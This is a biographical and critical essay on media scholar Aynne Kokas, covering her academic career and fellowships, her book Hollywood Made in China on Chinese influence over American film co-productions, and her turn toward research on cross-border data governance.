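# Aynne Kokas: career and main works of a scholar of US-China media and technology

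## Education, university posts and fellowships

Aynne Kokas is a professor of media studies at the University of Virginia and holds the C.K. Yen chair at its Miller Center, which studies the American presidency and public policy. She writes about US-China ties in media and technology. In her first book, *Hollywood Made in China* (2017), she argues that Chinese investment and regulation have transformed the American commercial media industry. In her second, *Trafficking Data* (2022), she argues that the way Silicon Valley companies handle data helps China build infrastructure for control well beyond its borders.

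The two books belong to different fields. Kokas trained in media industry studies, which examines how companies make and finance film and television and how governments regulate them. Its scholars study budgets, contracts and crews as well as the films themselves. In mid-career she began working on data governance, the laws, company rules and technical arrangements that determine who may collect, store, move and use data.

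### Chinese, film school and the film business

Kokas earned a BA in political science and Chinese at the University of Michigan. Her early, undated CV lists no year for the degree. The earliest fellowship it lists, from 2002–2003, was in the Asia-Pacific Leadership Program of the East-West Center, a research and education institute in Honolulu, and included time in Thailand and Washington. In 2003 she spoke at a youth forum in Bangkok about the growth of China's film industry after the country joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001.

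Kokas then studied at the Beijing Film Academy in 2003–2004 on a fellowship from the Chinese Ministry of Education. She recalled in the University of Virginia's *Faculty Profile*, an interview from her first years at the university, that she studied filmmaking and acting at the academy and directed short films in Mandarin.

Kokas then held several short jobs in China and the United States. In 2004 she was a distribution consultant for Huayi Taihe, a film investment company in Beijing, where she planned the distribution strategy for Xie Dong, an early Chinese independent filmmaker. She also set up what she describes as the first international market focus group by a Chinese production company. In 2005–2006 she worked as a market analyst at Manifest Films in Santa Monica, studying film finance and production in Greater China and judging whether investment there was viable for a producer of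 *The Joy Luck Club*. In 2007 she translated Chinese and coached dialect for an episode of the television series *Bones*. Her own CV is the only source for most of these details. The jobs dealt with practical matters she later studied as a scholar, such as who pays for a film and whether it will sell across the Pacific.

By then Kokas was a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where she held a scholarship from 2004. She received an MA in comparative and cultural studies, covering Chinese and Korean, in 2008. Her early conference papers were close readings of films and fiction, on topics such as the storytelling in Wong Kar-wai's *2046* and the body in avant-garde Shanghai literature. From 2010 her papers were mostly about film companies, theme parks and joint productions.

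Between the two groups of papers, Kokas spent a year in Shanghai (2008–2009) on a Fulbright grant, from the US government's academic exchange program. She held the grant at East China Normal University, according to the Miller Center's *Aynne Kokas* profile. She also appeared as a guest host on a local English-language television program, once to discuss the making of blockbuster co-productions in Shanghai. It seems likely that this year shifted her focus from Chinese film to the Chinese film industry, though the change may have begun earlier, since she had won a grant to develop a dissertation proposal in visual culture the summer before she took the MA.

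She completed her PhD in Asian languages and cultures, specializing in contemporary Chinese media, in June 2012. Her dissertation, *Shot in Shanghai: Sino-U.S. Post-WTO Media Co-Production*, is about films and programs that Chinese and U.S. companies made together after China joined the World Trade Organization. Theodore Huters, a scholar of Chinese literature, and John Caldwell, a professor of cinema and media studies, co-chaired her committee. Caldwell works in production studies, which examines how film and television workers do their jobs and how they understand them. In 2013 the dissertation won the best dissertation award from the Global Communication section of the International Communication Association, a scholarly society for media and communication researchers. Her CV lists this in one place as the association's award, but the fuller entry attributes it to the section.

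The pairing of supervisors helped prepare Kokas to read Chinese rules and trade news in the original and to follow a production through its financing, shooting and distribution. A Hollywood specialist who reads no Chinese depends on American executives and translated summaries to learn what Chinese regulators want, while a specialist in Chinese literature may know little about how a studio budgets a film or why it would accept a Chinese partner. In the early CV she listed professional proficiency in Mandarin, research proficiency in Korean, and experience with film scheduling software, R for statistics and Gephi for mapping networks.

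### Rice University, 2012–2014

Kokas spent the two years after the doctorate at Rice University in Houston, holding two posts at once. One was a postdoctoral fellowship at the Chao Center for Asian Studies, officially in sustainability. That focus explains why Kokas taught a course on global environmental media alongside one on transnational Asian media, and took part in a seminar on the culture of energy in 2012–2013.

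Kokas's other post, which had more bearing on her later career, was as a fellow in Chinese media studies at the Baker Institute for Public Policy, a think tank at Rice named after former secretary of state James A. Baker III. Her research on film and social media had an audience there interested in trade and foreign policy. She helped organize an event on the politics of reform in China for the institute's twentieth anniversary. In the summer of 2013, she was a visiting fellow at the Shanghai Institute for International Studies, a Chinese foreign-policy think tank.

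Kokas remained connected with the Baker Institute after the job ended. She was an affiliated scholar there during her early years at the University of Virginia, and *Aynne Kokas*, her profile on the university's media studies department site, lists her as a non-resident scholar. Under this arrangement, common at American think tanks, a researcher contributes to an institute while working elsewhere.

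### The rise through the ranks at Virginia

Kokas joined UVA's Department of Media Studies as an assistant professor in 2014. Early on, she taught a summer course in Hong Kong, "Hollywood Goes to Asia", for students from the United States, Hong Kong, Korea and mainland China. She was also turning her dissertation into a book. The early CV still lists the manuscript as *Shot in Shanghai*, and it later became "China's Hollywood, Hollywood's China". The University of California Press published it in 2017 under its final title.

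Kokas's first formal tie to the Miller Center came two years after the book, when she became a Faculty Senior Fellow. The University of Virginia's Department of Media Studies announced the appointment on July 17, 2019, in *Aynne Kokas has been announced as a Miller Center Faculty Senior Fellow* (2019). The university's governing board, the Board of Visitors, approved her promotion to associate professor in June 2020, effective August 25, according to its *Faculty Personnel Approved by the BOV on June 4, 2020* (2020). The "t" beside her name in that document marks an appointment "without term", meaning with tenure.

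The start of the C.K. Yen chair is harder to date. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists only the media studies post in *Dr. Aynne Kokas*, a biography from Kokas's years as an assistant professor. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, describes Kokas as C.K. Yen Professor and still an associate professor, with *Trafficking Data* as her newest book. Kokas therefore received the chair before becoming a full professor, and almost certainly after August 2020.

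Kokas probably became a full professor between late 2022, when *Trafficking Data* came out, and 2025. She was not promoted in the large round of June 2024, since the University of Virginia Board of Visitors' *Approved Personnel Actions* (2024) does not include her among the new professors. But the UVA East Asia Center's *Faculty* list gives her rank as professor, in an entry that also notes a leave of absence for the academic year 2024–25. The board therefore promoted her either in an earlier round, perhaps in 2023, or soon after June 2024. The *Aynne Kokas* profile at the Karsh Institute, UVA's institute for the study of democracy, has not been fully updated and calls her an associate professor in the heading but a professor in the text.

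### What the chair involves

The Miller Center brings scholars and former officials together, often in public, to discuss the presidency, foreign policy and current crises. Kokas has taken part in its events with historians, lawyers and diplomats, including an online discussion of several simultaneous world crises facing American policymakers.

The clearest account of a professor's duties at the center comes from the creation of a different chair, named for the economist James R. Schlesinger. The center's director of external relations told the student newspaper, The Cavalier Daily, that the holder would teach, join in the center's academic programs and do independent research (*Miller Center gains new professorship*, 2007). Kokas's activities fit that description, but the terms of the Yen chair may differ.

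Kokas's C.K. Yen chair is in US-China relations, as shown by the full title of an earlier holder, the historian Chen Jian, who was C.K. Yen Professor of Chinese-American Relations (UNC Press' *Jian Chen*). Brantly Womack, a specialist in foreign affairs, also held the chair. The East Asia Center still lists both Womack and Kokas as holding it, but Womack is now an emeritus professor, so his entry is most likely out of date. Before taking the chair, Kokas had become known for studying film studios.

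### Other posts at UVA and in Sweden

Kokas also became director of UVA's East Asia Center, which connects the university's specialists on the region across departments, while she was still an associate professor. Leonard Schoppa, a professor of politics, was interim director during her leave in 2024–25, according to the University of Virginia's *Leonard Schoppa* page.

Whether Kokas returned as director is less certain, but she probably held the post at the start of 2026. Lund University's *Aynne Kokas* profile, written for an appointment that the Swedish university announced in February 2026, includes the directorship in her "current position", and the Miller Center also lists it. There is no firm evidence either way for the months since. The media studies department's profile did not mention the directorship in July 2026, but this is weak evidence that she had left, because the profile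 also omits some of her other roles, including her work at the Karsh Institute.

Two smaller roles at UVA reflect Kokas's turn toward technology. In September 2023 the university made her a senior faculty fellow in its research office to work on techno-authoritarianism, the use of digital technology to support authoritarian rule (UVA East Asia Center, *Aynne Kokas Designated as VPR Senior Faculty Fellow*). She is also one of the faculty leaders of the Digital Technology for Democracy Lab at the Karsh Institute.

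Kokas's appointment in Sweden is a part-time visiting professorship, hosted by Lund University's Centre for East and South-East Asian Studies. She chose Lund partly for its links to major ports, since her new research concerns ports and digital infrastructure. *Global Visiting Professors Programme at Lund University a great success* (Lundström, 2026) reports that the university had planned to hire 25 people from abroad and took 45, out of 1,327 applicants.

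Lund University's profiles of Kokas don't give dates for her visiting professorship, but the general terms suggest them. Lund's *Vacancy announcement* offered visiting professors in the humanities and theology two-year posts at a fifth of full time. They did not have to move to Sweden, though Lund expected them to carry out their duties there. The neuroscientist Morten Overgaard, from the same intake, is appointed until 2028, according to his home university's *Morten Overgaard appointed Visiting Professor at Lund University* (Aarhus University), so Kokas's term is probably 2026 to 2028. She may work more than a fifth of full time, because the terms allowed for more where there was outside money, and Sweden's Einar Hansen Allhem Foundation funds her post.

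### Fellowships and testimony

Before moving to Virginia, Kokas held several fellowships, including a Fulbright and one from the Chinese government. The Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit that funds social research, supported her dissertation proposal in 2007. In 2011–2012 she was a fellow of the Connected Viewing Project, a research program on digital media audiences run by the University of California, Santa Barbara and Warner Bros. A studio therefore helped sponsor her early research, as is common in media industry studies.

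The later awards are mostly national ones. None of the following appears in the early CV:

- a fellowship from the Library of Congress
- a fellowship from the National Endowment for the Humanities, the federal agency that funds humanities research
- a fellowship at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a Washington institute where academics work alongside policy specialists
- Japan's Abe Fellowship, for research on policy questions of concern to Japan and the United States

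The Mellon Foundation has also funded Kokas's work. She is also a fellow of the Public Intellectuals Program, through which the National Committee on United States-China Relations prepares China specialists to speak to policymakers and the public. She moved from fixed-term to life membership at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

Kokas has testified in Washington before the Senate Finance Committee, which handles trade and taxes; the House Foreign Affairs Committee; the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, which monitors human rights and the rule of law there; and the US International Trade Commission, an independent agency that investigates trade and its effects on American industry. The media studies department does not list the China commission, but the Miller Center and the Karsh Institute do. Trade is a main concern of two of the four bodies, which fits her work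 on films, and later data, as goods that cross borders under government rules.

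## Hollywood Made in China (2017)

Kokas's first book describes how doing business in China has changed the American companies themselves, in the stories they tell and the partners they work with. The press had already covered Hollywood's growing sales there at length. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which hosted Kokas in February 2017 to discuss the book, said the effect was most prominent among large conglomerates that rely on global brands. By that account, Disney would be affected far more than a producer of small dramas.

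*Hollywood Made in China* draws on policy analysis, fieldwork, and interviews with chief executives, directors and film workers in Beijing, Shanghai and Los Angeles. Researchers need such interviews because published regulations set out what a studio may do in China but contain little about what an official said to a producer about a script.

### From the dissertation to the book

In the Pacific Arts Movement's *Shanghai Calling Q&A with Professor Aynne Kokas*, Kokas recalled that when she proposed a dissertation on Hollywood and China in 2007, her committee told her it was impossible because there was no relationship between the two to write about.

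Five years later Kokas (2012), in *Shot in Shanghai*, described the people, from day laborers to directors, who made joint productions in the city and at the nearby Hengdian World Studios. She built the dissertation on three ideas. The first was Shanghai's brand as a place for international business. The second was the "production ecosystem", the hierarchy of flexible go-betweens who keep a shoot running at a studio site. The third was the "comprador", a late Qing dynasty word for a Chinese agent of foreign merchants, which Kokas revived for the people who broker film deals between the two countries.

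Much of this went into the book, including the compradors, the film crews and a long treatment of Ang Lee's *Lust, Caution* (2007). The book no longer frames its argument around Shanghai, and it adds chapters on trade policy, Disney and industry forums. According to the SSRC, which had funded Kokas's early research, an intermediate version of the manuscript had "Social Networks" in its subtitle. She published on Chinese social media separately.

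In her dissertation, Kokas argued that co-production in Shanghai loosened a state-run film system centered on Beijing. In the book, she focuses more on what the Chinese state could obtain from Hollywood.

### How the quota gave regulators leverage

When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, it legalized more kinds of foreign investment in films. But it kept tight control of its theaters through the revenue-sharing quota, a yearly limit on foreign films whose distributors receive a share of Chinese ticket sales. The limit was 20 films until 2012, when the government raised it to 34, as China Daily reported. American studios receive 25 percent of Chinese ticket revenue for films within the quota, according to Fortune's *China to review film limits as box office growth slows* (2016). China's share of worldwide ticket sales rose from 7.5 percent in 2012 to 18.8 percent in 2015.

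A studio with an expensive film therefore needed one of the few quota places, which the Chinese state allocated. The film also had to pass censorship and obtain a release date. Studios could avoid the quota by selling a film outright for a flat fee, but gave up any share of the box office.

The more attractive way around the quota was the official co-production, a film made jointly with a Chinese company. Regulators treat such a film as domestic, so it falls outside the quota. It can also use private Chinese distributors, which Kokas described in her dissertation as more efficient than the monopoly that handled imports. In return, the State Administration of Press, Publication, Radio, Film and Television, then the main media regulator, had to oversee and accredit the film at every stage of production, as Kokas explained in a talk at the Paulson Institute, an American think tank on US-China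 relations. This oversight is central to her argument. Censors can demand cuts to a finished import or reject it, but they can influence a co-production's script before filming begins.

*Iron Man 3* (2013) took about $121 million in China as an import, so at 25 percent the studio's share would have been roughly $30 million. Official co-productions have no fixed rate. The partners divide the revenue by contract, according to *Finding the right balance in co-productions* (Liu, 2014), and the law firm Charltons says that foreign producers generally get a larger share than they would under the quota. If a contract had given the studio a hypothetical 40 percent, its share of the same ticket sales would have been about $48 million, or $18 million more. Each additional percentage point would have added $1.2 million. This comparison leaves out whatever the studio would have conceded to its Chinese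 partner.

Few films took this route. Of the 73 co-productions that China approved in 2016, 12 were with American partners. China also exceeded its official quota, admitting 38 revenue-sharing films in 2016, when box-office growth had slowed to 3.6 percent. Caixin Global's *China Turns Blind Eye to Quota-Busting Foreign Film Imports* (2018) cites an analyst who said the government might be testing a wider opening without making it official. By 2018 the number was 42, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. This flexibility probably increased the regulators' leverage, since studios had no right to the extra places.

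### *Iron Man 3* and the "faux-production"

*Iron Man 3* is also one of Kokas's main cases. In *Book Excerpt*, which the trade site China Film Insider ran the week before the book's publication, Kokas explains that the film began as an official co-production between Disney, its subsidiary Marvel Studios and DMG Entertainment, an American-run company with a Chinese license. Chinese censors regularly visited the set and gave notes on the script. The film then failed to qualify as a co-production and entered China as one of the year's 34 quota films, so it had to pass a further review as an import.

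Kokas calls this a "faux-production", meaning a film that is approved as a co-production for at least part of the process but that either the producer or the Chinese government later declines to complete as one. The science-fiction film *Looper* (2012) was another example. Its director, Rian Johnson, told an interviewer that he had chosen to shoot in Shanghai instead of Paris to take advantage of the co-production policy. In such cases the studio accepts Chinese oversight during production but still receives the terms given to imported films.

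Marvel made a separate Chinese version of *Iron Man 3*, adding scenes of Chinese doctors preparing to operate on the hero with the help of acupuncture, as well as an advertisement for a drink from the dairy company Yili. Chinese viewers ridiculed the additions online. Kokas accepts that the film was not a clear victory for Chinese soft power, the ability to win influence by attraction. Marvel took a share of the box office that might otherwise have gone to Chinese films.

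The extra scenes affected only audiences in China. The change to the villain, the Mandarin, is more relevant to a claim about Hollywood as a whole. He is Chinese in the comic books but not in the film. Marvel said its reasons were creative, and Kokas replies only that the choice "raises questions". She has good evidence that Chinese officials had unusual access to a big American production, but much weaker evidence that they altered the version everyone else saw, because Marvel also had reason to drop an old racial caricature regardless of Beijing's views.

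### *Doctor Strange*, *Mulan* and *Abominable*

Kokas (2023) discusses the Mandarin again in *Corporate Complicity*, her written testimony to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China. She states that the character was non-Chinese only in the Chinese version of *Iron Man 3*. This is wrong, and it contradicts her own book.

The testimony contains a similar mistake about Marvel's *Doctor Strange* (2016). Kokas states that the Ancient One was a Tibetan monk in the original version of the film, and that the Chinese version made the character a Celtic woman to avoid offending Beijing over Tibet. The character is a Tibetan monk in the comics, but Tilda Swinton played the part in the film shown worldwide. The Guardian article Kokas cites, "Tilda Swinton Cast as Tibetan to Placate China, Says Doctor Strange Writer", is about the casting of the film itself.

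The corrected example fits Kokas's thesis better, since a change made for one market would have reached all of them. But it still depends on one writer's explanation, and Kokas notes in the testimony that both characters were racial stereotypes, which gave the studio another reason to change them.

Kokas reads Disney's *Mulan* (2020), which came out after the book, as a worldwide release that echoes the Chinese government's own account of a central state that must come first and borderlands that are dangerous. She does not claim that anyone altered an earlier version. Her reading is an interpretation, and many tellings of a legend about a soldier defending an empire would lend themselves to it. The animated film *Abominable* (2019) is a more concrete case because it includes a map with the nine-dash line, which marks China's claim to most of the South China Sea. Anyone can check the image,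 although it does not establish who asked for it.

Direct proof that studios censor their own work is scarce. In remarks carried by the Miller Center, Kokas explained that studios admitting to it would face a backlash in the West, and that Chinese officials might blacklist their films to limit attention. Her explanation is plausible, but it means that a studio's silence can't count as evidence either way.

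### Theme parks, language schools and film crews

Much of the book is about ventures that last longer than a film. Kokas calls physical places built around a company's characters and values "brandscapes." Her main example is Shanghai Disneyland, which opened in June 2016. A park ties up land and capital for decades, while a co-production deal may end when the film comes out.

Disney could not operate television stations in China, so in 2005 it opened a chain of schools that taught children English with Disney characters and films. Kokas describes the classrooms as substitute screening rooms. In *Hollywood Made in China review*, Darrell William Davis (2018) writes that the schools produced a generation of fans who were ready for the park when it opened. But when Kokas visited the park, many of the visitors were middle-aged or elderly, which she told Shine in *Professor keeps finger on local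 media pulse* she had not expected, though it was a Monday and some had brought grandchildren.

Another chapter covers industry forums, many held alongside film festivals, where producers and investors meet officials. Participants have included Christopher Dodd, the former senator who headed Hollywood's trade association. Kokas treats these events as places where both sides work out what kinds of collaboration are acceptable.

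The last two chapters are about the workforce. Kokas first discusses the writers, directors, stars and producers whose names help sell a project, and then the location scouts, translators and logistics managers who deal with cultural differences and unequal power on the set. In an interview with Collins (2020), *Aynne Kokas on the Chinese Movie Industry*, Kokas said that Chinese companies had hired American editors, animators and scriptwriters, and that the Disney parks in Shanghai and Hong Kong had brought in American designers. Such collaboration helped weaken Hollywood's bargaining position because, as Kokas said, Hollywood had less to offer a Chinese partner as China developed its own experts.

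### Reviews and an award

Reviewers liked the account of film crews but disagreed about the rest of the book. In *Kokas, Hollywood Made in China, 2017*, Ying Zhu calls the book timely and informative and considers the final chapter, on crews, by far the best. But Zhu finds no single theory connecting the chapters, and suspects that Kokas arranged them around the interviews she could get and the cases that suited her argument. Kokas describes a Chinese state divided between expanding its film market and protecting it. Zhu objects that this leaves out the many Chinese filmmakers and media gatekeepers who want protection for their own patriotic reasons. Zhu also asks for better evidence of the link Kokas implies between China's early limit of ten revenue-sharing imports a year and the screening in Japan of *The Blue Kite*, a banned Chinese film.

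Both reviewers criticize the chapter on *Lust, Caution*. Zhu thinks it an odd choice for a book about blockbusters, and says that Kokas overlooks the film's Hong Kong co-producer, whose staff were closer to the daily work than the Beijing official she emphasizes. Davis thinks Kokas underestimates how much the film's sympathetic portrait of a wartime collaborator dismayed people in China. Zhu adds that "comprador" suggests "traitor" in China and would offend the people it describes. Kokas had chosen the word knowingly, and wrote in her dissertation of rehabilitating it to present such brokers as a bridge between cultures as well as a wedge.

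Davis is warmer overall, praising the book's clarity and even-handedness and calling "faux-production" a deft label. He mostly criticizes the presentation, saying that Kokas writes almost nothing about her own experience of China and leaves too much of her discussion of other scholars in the footnotes. He also notes that she omits online rumors that an actress won a leading role in *The Great Wall* (2016) because of the film's financing.

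Zhu's most serious objection is to the thesis. Zhu argues that Hollywood has long cut or softened material to avoid offending foreign audiences, so its concessions to China are not new and need not produce a Hollywood "made in China". The American industry also makes many films that are not blockbusters. Kokas has a partial answer in the co-production rules, under which a foreign government's officials review a film while it is being made, which goes further than trimming a finished film for export. But few American films were official co-productions, so Zhu's point holds for most of Hollywood's output.

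The Chinese American Librarians Association gave *Hollywood Made in China* (2017) its 2018 Best Book Award for non-fiction, citing its first-hand fieldwork and policy analysis. The publisher prints an endorsement from Michael Curtin, a media scholar who had served on Kokas's dissertation committee.

### American films in China since 2017

Kokas (2022) describes the relationship in harsher terms in *How Beijing Runs the Show in Hollywood*, an article in the Journal of Democracy. She argues that entertainment had moved from soft power to "sharp power", which works by pressure. China's government can threaten to shut a company out of its market, so American studios, brands and influencers limit what they say about the Uyghurs, Hong Kong, Tibet and Tiananmen Square. The article presents China as having the upper hand, whereas Davis had found no clear winners or losers in the book.

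A threat of this kind works only while studios have money to lose, and by then they had less to lose. The 2012 film agreement had expired in 2017 without a replacement. Kokas told Collins that eight of the ten highest-grossing films in China in 2019 were Chinese. She added that oversight of film had moved to a higher level of government, which left less room for the more liberal approach that cities such as Shanghai had once taken. In April 2025, during a trade war over tariffs, the China Film Administration announced that it would "moderately reduce" imports of American films, according to TheWrap's *China to ‘Moderately Reduce’ Number of US Film Imports in Response to Tariffs* (2025). The South China Morning Post (2025) reported that new Disney releases soon suggested Beijing was holding off on the cuts. A former head of Warner Bros. told NBC Miami that by that time studios were including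 much less Chinese revenue in their forecasts for a film, and sometimes none.

Kokas's account implies that China's influence on Hollywood should fade if studios expect nothing from the Chinese market, since they would have little reason to change scripts for it. She had also predicted, in a comment to CNN quoted by UVA Today, that studios without access to that market would have to cut their spending on blockbusters drastically. But the market never closed completely, so neither idea has been properly tested.

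American films have since recovered some ground. *What 'Zootopia 2's' success in China shows Hollywood* (Masunaga, 2025) reports that Disney's *Zootopia 2* became the top American film of 2025 in China, overtaking *Jurassic World Rebirth*, which had made $79 million there. In the summer of 2026, Chinese productions took almost 72 percent of the box office, and two Hollywood films came fourth and fifth, according to *China’s 2026 summer movie season box office reaches $1.75 billion* (Jiang, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. That August, *수입 영화 강세… 해외 제작사들, 중국 시장 맞춤 전략 우선* (CRI, 2026), a Korean-language report from China's state broadcaster, said foreign producers were putting strategies tailored to the Chinese market first. A state outlet has an interest in saying so, but Kokas's argument would predict this behavior once the money returned.

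Marvel is again the clearest case. *Will a star-studded lineup boost China's box office at year end?* (Li, 2026) reports that *Avengers: Doomsday* is due to open in China on December 16, 2026, two days before it opens in North America, and has set a first-day presale record for an imported film. *Iron Man 3* also opened in China first. Disney, which owns Marvel, also has the Shanghai park, so it would have reason to stay on good terms with Beijing even in a year when its films did badly.

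## How research on Chinese media led to research on data

Kokas gradually moved into studying data while she was still finishing her film book. In 2012 she advised a Hollywood studio on how Chinese film fans used the internet, and by 2018 she was urging other scholars of the media industries to study security. In 2014 she mainly wanted Washington to press China to open its digital media market, but four years later she was mainly criticizing the United States for failing to regulate data at home.

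### Film fans on Douban

Kokas studied Chinese film fans as a fellow of the Connected Viewing Project, which Warner Bros. helped run. In her CV, Kokas (2013) lists the fellowship at $1,000 plus expenses. The Carsey-Wolf Center (2012), the media research center behind the project, collected the fellows' reports for a meeting that September.

Kokas wrote about Douban, a Chinese site where users review films and get recommendations based on their stored preferences. She followed two Warner Bros. films, the second *Sherlock Holmes* and the second *Happy Feet*, which opened in China in January 2012 under the revenue-sharing quota. Users' comments suggested that people could see the films up to two months earlier. Douban made users curious about a film but could not direct them to a legal stream, and online ticket sales barely worked, so Kokas thought the site might be costing the studio money.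 She had also expected fans to stay active after the release, but eight months later the *Sherlock Holmes* page returned an error and the *Happy Feet* page led only to a coloring book. She studied only two films and did not measure lost ticket sales.

Kokas advised Warner Bros. to release films in China and the United States at the same time, to offer free short videos when it couldn't, and above all to find a partner with the regulators' backing. She argued that the partner mattered more than whether viewers paid by subscription or by the film, because an angry regulator could shut down either kind of service. Her example was Sina, whose microblog Weibo constantly irritated officials but survived because of the company's close ties to the government. She had drawn much the same lesson from co-productions.

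In this report Kokas treats users' preferences as marketing information and does not ask who else might read them. A report in the same collection by Jennifer Holt, who co-directed the center's Media Industries Project, is closer to Kokas's later subject. It covers which country's laws apply to media stored on servers abroad.

Kokas's study also led to a book chapter, *American Media Behind the Great Fire Wall*, in *Connected Viewing*, a collection edited by Holt and Sanson (2014). The Great Firewall is the system China uses to block foreign websites and censor online content. It was becoming a regular subject for her. She spoke in 2012 on access to streamed Chinese television, and in March 2013 she gave a lecture called "Bruce Willis and the Great Firewall of China".

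### The 2014 case for opening China's market

Kokas first made a full policy argument about digital platforms in *Building a Transparent Web*, a Baker Institute paper that Rice University announced on February 3, 2014, in *US should revisit media policy on China*. She began with trade law. When China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), it won protection for its media industries, most of which were state-owned and served a domestic audience. Kokas thought this protection reasonable, and she accepted that the film quota complied with WTO rules.

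She objected to extending the same protection to social media. China treated these sites as "audiovisual products", like films. Kokas argued that nobody could sensibly separate a video from the site that carried it, and that the sites also handled advertising, shopping and information. She called them the "ports" of the twenty-first century, citing a 2010 Google paper on trade and the free flow of information. Chinese internet companies were also no longer purely domestic, since they had users and investors abroad.

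Kokas called the result an under-discussed trade gap. China blocked Facebook and Twitter, and Google had left the mainland market after the government blocked many of its services. But Sina, Renren and the video site Youku Tudou could operate in the United States and list their shares there. Kokas wrote that Chinese web and social media companies had raised more than $43 billion on American markets. Her source was Google Finance, which lists share prices and market values, so the figure is probably the companies' market value rather than the amount they raised, though the imbalance in access does not depend on it.

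Kokas also argued that cybersecurity would improve if social networks could compete everywhere, because their security would have to be good enough for several markets, users could choose the safer services, and governments would know more about who was handling data and how. She gave no example of a market where this had happened. The United States was already open to Chinese platforms, and in her later work she describes that openness, combined with weak rules, as a large part of the danger.

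Above all, she called on Washington to put more pressure on China to let foreign companies in. Two of her four recommendations addressed the trade gap. She wanted the United States to file a new WTO complaint and to restrict Chinese media companies from raising American capital until access was more equal. She returned to the proposed capital restrictions in 2018.

Kokas also said Washington should restate that American companies must follow local law abroad. She meant this to reassure Beijing about its sovereignty. But a company that follows Chinese law may have to store its customers' data where Chinese officials can reach it, and by 2018 this was one of her main complaints.

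The remaining proposal looks most like her later work. Kokas wanted companies to report how they handled users' data, much as they report their finances to the Securities and Exchange Commission. She argued that American consumers needed protection, and mentioned the "post-Snowden era", the period after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. The rule would have applied to companies inside the United States, but it came last on her 2014 list and she gave it little space.

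### The Sony hack

In late 2014, hackers broke into Sony Pictures and released employee records and executives' emails. Threats followed against theaters planning to show *The Interview*, a Sony comedy about a plot to assassinate the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un. The events put a studio in Hollywood, the industry Kokas studied, at the center of a dispute about national security.

Kokas wrote about the attack in *Freedom Edition*, an online discussion with Braun, Gusterson and colleagues (2015). Press coverage had focused mainly on free speech, but she was more interested in how the US government had explained its accusation against North Korea. The FBI had blamed the country on December 19, citing internet addresses linked to it and similarities to earlier malicious software. Kokas wrote that the published evidence supported several explanations, and she repeated alternatives from the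 security expert Bruce Schneier, including that a former Sony employee was responsible. She argued that the public should demand better evidence before its government accuses a foreign state, and alluded to the limited information behind the invasion of Iraq.

She also noted that China had blacked out news of the hack. She saw this as a useful example of how Beijing avoids hacking allegations, but added that the silence raised questions about whether Chinese parties had taken part. The second inference is weak, because if Beijing generally avoids the subject, its silence about one attack reveals very little.

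The episode interested Kokas in how ordinary people come to see hacking as an international threat. She said almost nothing here about how companies should look after personal data, but she ended by warning about the Internet of Things, meaning household devices connected to the internet. She discussed the hack, the weaknesses of cloud storage and China's media market in a local radio interview, UVA Today's *Inside Charlottesville*. Film was still her main focus. A biography from early in her time at the University of Virginia describes her as revising the film manuscript and lists cybersecurity as a further interest.

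### From film investment to user data, 2018

In March 2018, while she was a fellow at the Wilson Center's Kissinger Institute on China and the United States, Kokas testified to a House subcommittee. Her written statement, Kokas (2018), *U.S. Responses to China's Influence Operations*, is about film and media investment and does not mention user data.

But she had changed her mind about where to act. She told the subcommittee that negotiators would struggle to make progress in China because media had such a political role there, so it was "perhaps even more important" to deal with American companies at home. She proposed barring Chinese media regulators from lobbying Hollywood executives at events in the United States. She also toughened her 2014 proposal, calling for a block on share listings by media companies from countries that broke their WTO commitments on film and television.

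Kokas also recommended that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examine investment in individual films, provided it got more money and expertise. CFIUS, a government body, reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. In her talk at the Paulson Institute, Kokas had said that CFIUS reviews of Chinese entertainment deals were now common. The committee also reviewed technology deals, so anyone following Chinese investment in Hollywood would soon have run into questions about data.

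Eight months later, Kokas argued in *Platform Patrol*, a paper in the *Journal of Asian Studies*, that scholars of the media industries needed to move their research into security. She began with Apple, which had refused to help the FBI get into a user's phone after the 2015 San Bernardino attack. Yet in 2017 Apple agreed to store Chinese customers' data through a joint venture controlled by a company funded by the Guizhou provincial government. Kokas attributed the difference to Apple's need for the Chinese market.

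Apple was complying with China's 2017 cybersecurity law, which imposed data localization, a requirement to store data in the country where it was collected. The law applied to information that officials considered critical, a category Kokas called broad. It was based on cyber sovereignty, the Chinese government's doctrine that each state may govern the internet and data within its reach without foreign interference. Kokas describes the servers the law required as government-owned in one passage and as Chinese-owned in others. The difference matters because, if the owner were private, officials would have to go through it to get the data.

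Much of the article is about gaps in American protections. In 2015 the US and Chinese governments agreed not to steal companies' intellectual property by hacking. Kokas pointed out that the agreement doesn't cover information shared between an American company and a Chinese one in a joint venture, because that sharing is an internal company matter. The agreement's definition of intellectual property might also protect the structure of a database but not the personal information in it. CFIUS could review a proposed takeover but had little power over one it had already approved. An August 2018 law expanded its remit to include access to Americans' data, though Kokas thought the law still neglected assets that foreign owners already held.

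American companies could lose customers' data with little penalty. After a huge breach in 2013, the retailer Target settled with its customers and with Visa, but the Securities and Exchange Commission brought no case against it. Kokas concluded that this hands-off approach protected "neither consumers nor national competitiveness".

The article makes a stronger case about these gaps than about what China had obtained through them. Kokas claims that the United States was in effect ceding authority over vast amounts of data, but the Apple case is mostly about customers in China. As evidence that it reached further, she cites reports from some people with US-based Apple accounts who said they were notified that their data was moving too.

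She still makes the trade argument, citing the 2014 paper several times and complaining that China does not give foreign companies the access its own companies have in the United States. She also continued to write about Hollywood. "Chilling Netflix", her article on the Chinese market's influence on American entertainment, also dates from 2018. The Wilson Center posted the opening of *Platform Patrol* under its Kissinger Institute, where she had been working when she testified about film.

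### A book called "Data Trafficking"

Kokas worked on her second book in 2019 as a fellow of the Kluge Center, which hosts scholars at the Library of Congress, according to the Library of Congress' *25 for 25, "Trafficking Data"*. She was still a fellow in April 2020, when she described the project, then titled "Data Trafficking: Intimate Trade between China and the United States", to Breiner (2020) in *Data and Surveillance in China and the United States*. "Data trafficking" became her term for moving people's data across borders through commercial products, without meaningful consent, to a government's advantage.

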